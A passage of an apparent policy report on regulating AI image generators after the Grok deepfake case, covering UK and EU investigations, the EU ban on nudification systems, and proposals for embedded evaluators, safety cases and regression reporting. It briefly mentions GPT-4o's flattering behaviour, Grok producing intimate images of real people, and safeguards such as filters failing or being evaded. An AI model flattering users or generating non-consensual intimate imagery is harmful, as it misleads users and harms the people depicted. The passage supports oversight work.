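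The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February, covering both the development and the deployment of Grok. The investigation was still going on in October, according to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026).

In February and March, Ofcom also tested the product itself in what it called a behavioural audit of X and Grok, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. This kind of audit tests everything between the user's request and the finished picture, including filters and rewritten prompts. It doesn't require the company's help, but it only describes the product during the testing period and can't show why a safeguard failed.

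On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that users who had not proved their age could access some pornography on X, and that X fixed this when told. This fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision on the Grok images after nine months.

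The European Commission opened its case on 26 January. It is examining whether X should have sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions, as Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports. The case was still undecided in early December. Regulators have to gather evidence and let the company respond, which takes time. Meanwhile, the company can change the model, the filters and the instructions again, so the final decision may describe a version that is no longer in use.

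### The EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery

The Grok case also led to a new law. The EU amended the AI Act with a regulation published on 24 July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools*. Since 2 December, the regulation has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of people without their consent.

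According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The second category matters most for general image generators because it depends on a product's safeguards. A fine-tune far too small to make someone a provider under the one-third rule could still leave a product without adequate safeguards. A developer that relies on concept erasure would need to retest after later fine-tuning, since erased content can return.

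The meaning of "reasonable" is not yet settled. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines and will accept comments until 8 January 2027. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Enforcement of the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes started slowly. The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the national bodies responsible for the AI Act, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission did ask Google, Apple and Meta that day what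 they were doing about such apps on their services.

Two months earlier, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Targeted and Ignored* that the EU's existing rules apply only after the harm is done, rely on victims to find and report the pictures, and put the strongest duties on large platforms, although most of the material is on small sites. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. Some of these links were weak, such as old search results. They found that manipulated pictures of eight members, all women, were still online.

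Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover both the misuse of open-weight models and sites that direct users to undressing apps. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best answer when regulators have yet to enforce the existing ones. Early experience gives her view some support, because a ban on unsafe systems requires someone to test them, and several countries have not decided who will do this.

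### Evaluators inside companies

One proposal is to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access to unreleased models and the record of changes. They could compare the old and new versions directly, with and without the filters. Outsiders can sometimes detect statistically that a service has changed, but they usually can't find the cause. Even with access to the code, Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to trace one bug in Claude Code.

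Embedded evaluators would also hear about changes that the company considers too small to report. For example, an evaluator at X could have asked in December 2025 why the company was about to let Grok edit strangers' photographs without first doing a risk assessment.

The largest developers could manage the cost, but it would be heavy for a small company that fine-tunes an open model. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because evaluators would see trade secrets and perhaps users' private conversations. Evaluators might also hesitate to criticise a company they depend on for access.

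How much evaluators delay changes depends on their powers. If they had to approve every change, they could hold up repairs as well as risky updates. OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce its flattery, and waiting for approval would have prolonged the harm. It would make more sense to let developers restore an old version or tighten a safeguard immediately and have evaluators review the change afterwards.

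### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested requiring one before training continues. Most release tests come at the end of training, when the developer has already paid for the model and wants to launch it. Under this requirement, the developer would have to explain earlier why it is safe to continue.

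The developer of an image editor might claim that fewer than one in 10,000 attempts to undress someone in a photograph will succeed. To support this with 95% confidence, it would have to run about 30,000 varied attempts with no successes. The case would also list what the result depends on, such as a particular filter and set of weights. If the developer later replaces the filter, it is clear that this part of the argument no longer holds and that someone has to run the attempts again. Neither a computing threshold nor an annual audit provides such a specific trigger for retesting.

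The main objection is that the developer writes the argument. X also wrote its own risk reports, and they left out Grok. An independent reviewer would have to look for missing risks as well as check the evidence. Publishing the whole argument could help people evade the filters it describes, but if it were kept secret, the public would have to trust the reviewer.

Stopping to prepare a new case could also delay training by weeks. This delay is easier to justify for a model that acts on its own with access to the internet than for one being trained to draw hands more accurately. The burden should probably depend on what the model could do if the case were wrong.

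### Mandatory reports of regressions

Governments could also require developers to report regressions. From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, so a slow investigation delays the report. If someone else has modified the model, the original developer may explain that its knowledge of the incident is limited.

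A wider reporting duty would cover lost safeguards and perhaps serious changes in behaviour. Developers currently choose what to publish after a failure. OpenAI published no test scores for the flattering version of GPT-4o, and Microsoft didn't release its benchmark for Bing's image update. With comparable reports, regulators could learn which tests tend to miss which faults.

If the reporting threshold is too low, regulators will receive too many false alarms. Suppose a developer makes 100 changes a year and runs 20 independent tests on each, and each test has a 5% chance of failing when nothing is wrong. Even if none of the changes did any harm, the developer would have to report about 100 regressions a year. Requiring reports only for failures that recur in a second, independent test would reduce that to about five, but the developer would also miss more small but real regressions.

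Developers also have a reason to test less if they must report every failure they find. Regulators could counter this by requiring a minimum set of tests and by treating late discovery more harshly than prompt disclosure. Employees may provide another check. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law creates confidential channels and protects staff who raise safety concerns.

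People could use a public report that a filter has stopped working to abuse the product, so the regulator would need to receive the report in confidence and publish it after the repair. Customers would benefit from immediately seeing a report that pictures have become blurred, which carries no such risk.
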